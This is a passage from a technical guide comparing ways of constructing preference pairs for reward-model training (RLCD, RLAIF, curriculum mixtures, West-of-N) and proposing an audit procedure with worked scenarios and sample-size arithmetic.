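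The closest comparison is *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gave every recipe the same number of pairs and labeled the RLAIF pairs with LLaMA-3.3-70B, a far stronger judge than those in the RLCD experiments. The study then trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4o to compare the policies' responses with the untrained model's. The table shows average win rates over five runs for Gemma-1-2B.

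| Training pairs | Harmlessness, % | Helpfulness, % | Summaries, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 83 | 87 | 77 |
| RLAIF | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| RLAIF-style pairs, in order from easy to hard | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | 92 | 93 | 88 |

RLCD and RLAIF perform about equally on two tasks, and RLAIF does slightly better on summaries. With LLaMA-3-8B, RLAIF also did better on harmlessness, by 88% to 85%. RLCD thus lost its advantage when the judge was strong, as the break-even would suggest. However, differences of 1 to 3 points are close to the variation between runs.

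The last row is a mixture in which the reward model learns first from RLCD-style pairs, then from "bridging" pairs that pair an ordinary response with one from a negative or positive prompt, and finally from ordinary pairs with the judge's labels. Each of the four stages uses a quarter of the prompts, so the judge labels only a quarter of the pairs. Most of the gain on harmlessness and summaries seems to come from the order, since sorting ordinary pairs by the reward model's own score differences already added 7 and 5 points. The mixture added another 2 to 5 points. Bridging pairs are still a useful compromise, because one of the two responses is on-policy and the contrast is roughly half as large.

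### An audit and decision procedure

Without a published comparison that matches their own set-up, developers can run a small one:

1. Make a few thousand pairs with each candidate recipe, using the same prompts. Draw 200 at random from each, and have people choose the better response without seeing the recorded label.
2. Measure how likely the responses are under the policy with its ordinary prompt.
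3. Train a small reward model on each recipe's pairs, with the same starting model and the same budget. Include a mixture as one of the recipes, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
4. Compare the reward models on one set of on-policy pairs and on best-of-N selection.
5. Choose the recipe that does best on the policy's responses, or mix recipes if each does better on different kinds of pair.

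At 80% accuracy, an audit of 200 pairs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The difference between two recipes then has a standard error of about 4 points, so the audit can't resolve gaps under about 8 points. Resolving a 4-point gap would take almost 800 pairs per recipe. Many audits are smaller. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers checked the evaluation judge on 50 comparisons per task, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 points at the same accuracy.

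Comparing two labels for the same pairs, such as a constructed label and a judge's verdict, takes fewer human checks if people check only pairs where the labels disagree. Where the labels agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. If the labels disagree on 20% of pairs and people check 200 of those, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. The developer should also add some close pairs to the audit, because a random sample of 200 on-policy pairs would include only about 22 of them.

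For the likelihood check, the average log-probability per token is easier to compare than the total, which mostly reflects length. If 40% of the responses from a negative prompt have averages below the 5th percentile of the policy's own samples, that prompt is producing text the policy rarely writes. No particular percentage makes a recipe unacceptable. An answer with an ordinary likelihood can still contain a misleading cue, so the developer should also compare the length, format and refusal rate of the preferred and rejected responses.

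Methods that produce the same number of pairs can require very different amounts of generation and judging. For 50,000 prompts, RLCD needs 100,000 responses and no judge, while RLAIF needs the same number of responses and at least 50,000 verdicts. West-of-N with N = 64 needs 3.2 million responses and, with a knockout tournament, 4.7 million comparisons. With N = 8, it needs 400,000 responses and 500,000 comparisons. If generation and judging take up much of the budget, the reward models should be compared at equal budgets as well as at equal numbers of pairs.

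*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has a good design for the best-of-N test. It samples eight responses for each of 1,000 held-out prompts once, then reuses them for every method, random seed and labelling budget. All the reward models therefore choose from the same responses, which removes one source of chance differences. Two independent reward models then score the chosen responses, and the result is the gain in score over a random choice. A developer should also have people check some of these choices.

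Accuracy should not be the only measure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 16% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data halved the average score difference between better and worse responses for a DeBERTa reward model. For Gemma-2-2B, it took 33%. This loss was largely not visible in pairwise accuracy. The correlation between score and length also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, when the labels no longer carried any information about preferences. Reporting the score differences and the correlation with length takes almost no extra work.

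If a shifted recipe scores better in the label audit but worse on the policy's responses, the shift probably hurts more than the better labels help. Adding on-policy pairs, or finishing training with them, is then a better remedy than strengthening the contrast. If two recipes perform too similarly to tell apart, the cheaper one is a reasonable choice for best-of-4 sampling, but the on-policy recipe is safer for long reinforcement learning runs.

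### A weak judge and a clear attribute

Suppose a developer can use only a small model as the judge and wants household advice to warn about damage, such as shrinking a wool jumper in hot water. The generator can easily include or leave out such a warning. In the audit, the judge is right on 60% of on-policy pairs and the constructed labels are right on 85%. The 25-point difference is almost six standard errors, so the constructed labels are clearly more accurate.

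The main danger is that the reward model will score warnings highly in every context. The developer can add pairs in which the warning is irrelevant and the better response omits it, and can keep the two responses in each pair similar in length. Judging by Yang and colleagues' mixture, it would help if even a fifth of the pairs were human-labelled. If the resulting reward model still chooses worse responses than the RLAIF reward model in the best-of-N test, the developer should reduce the contrast or switch to bridging pairs, even though the shifted pairs have better labels.

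### A strong judge and subtle differences

Now suppose the policy already gives sound advice, and the judge labels 91% of the policy's pairs correctly. Contrasting prompts would need a $\Delta$ of about $1.9\,\sigma_G$ to match that accuracy, and more than half of the close pairs would disappear. The reward model learns the difference between "dry it flat" and "hang it up to dry" from those close pairs. On-policy pairs labelled by the judge are the better default here, with human labels for some of the closest pairs. West-of-N with a moderate N is worth testing if the audit finds no sign that the judge favours length or style.

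Shifted pairs can still supply examples of serious mistakes that the policy rarely makes. If a mistake appears only once in a thousand answers, a light edit can insert it into an otherwise ordinary response.

### A task with checkable answers

For code, mathematics or planning, a program can often supply the label. The developer samples several responses from the policy, checks them with the program and pairs one that passes with one that fails. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) selects pairs this way from 64 samples per planning problem. In one example, the preferred solution satisfies all the constraints and the rejected one satisfies none. The paper uses the pairs as examples in a prompt rather than to train a reward model, but the selection would work for either purpose.

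A usable pair requires at least one success and one failure. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ samples include both is $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. With a success rate of 5%, this is 34% for eight samples and 96% for 64. With a success rate of 0.1%, even 64 samples give a usable pair only 6% of the time.

Shifted pairs are useful for problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. One of the datasets that Chen and colleagues train on pairs correct programs with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. Its creators removed comments that revealed the errors, so that a reward model could not use them to identify the broken program. The developer should still measure the reward model on the policy's own failed programs.

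When the check is fast and complete, the developer can use its result directly as the reward and skip the reward model. A reward model is more useful when the check is slow, or when readers also care about qualities the check can't measure, such as whether the code is easy to follow. Labels for those qualities depend on judgement, so the developer needs to audit them separately.
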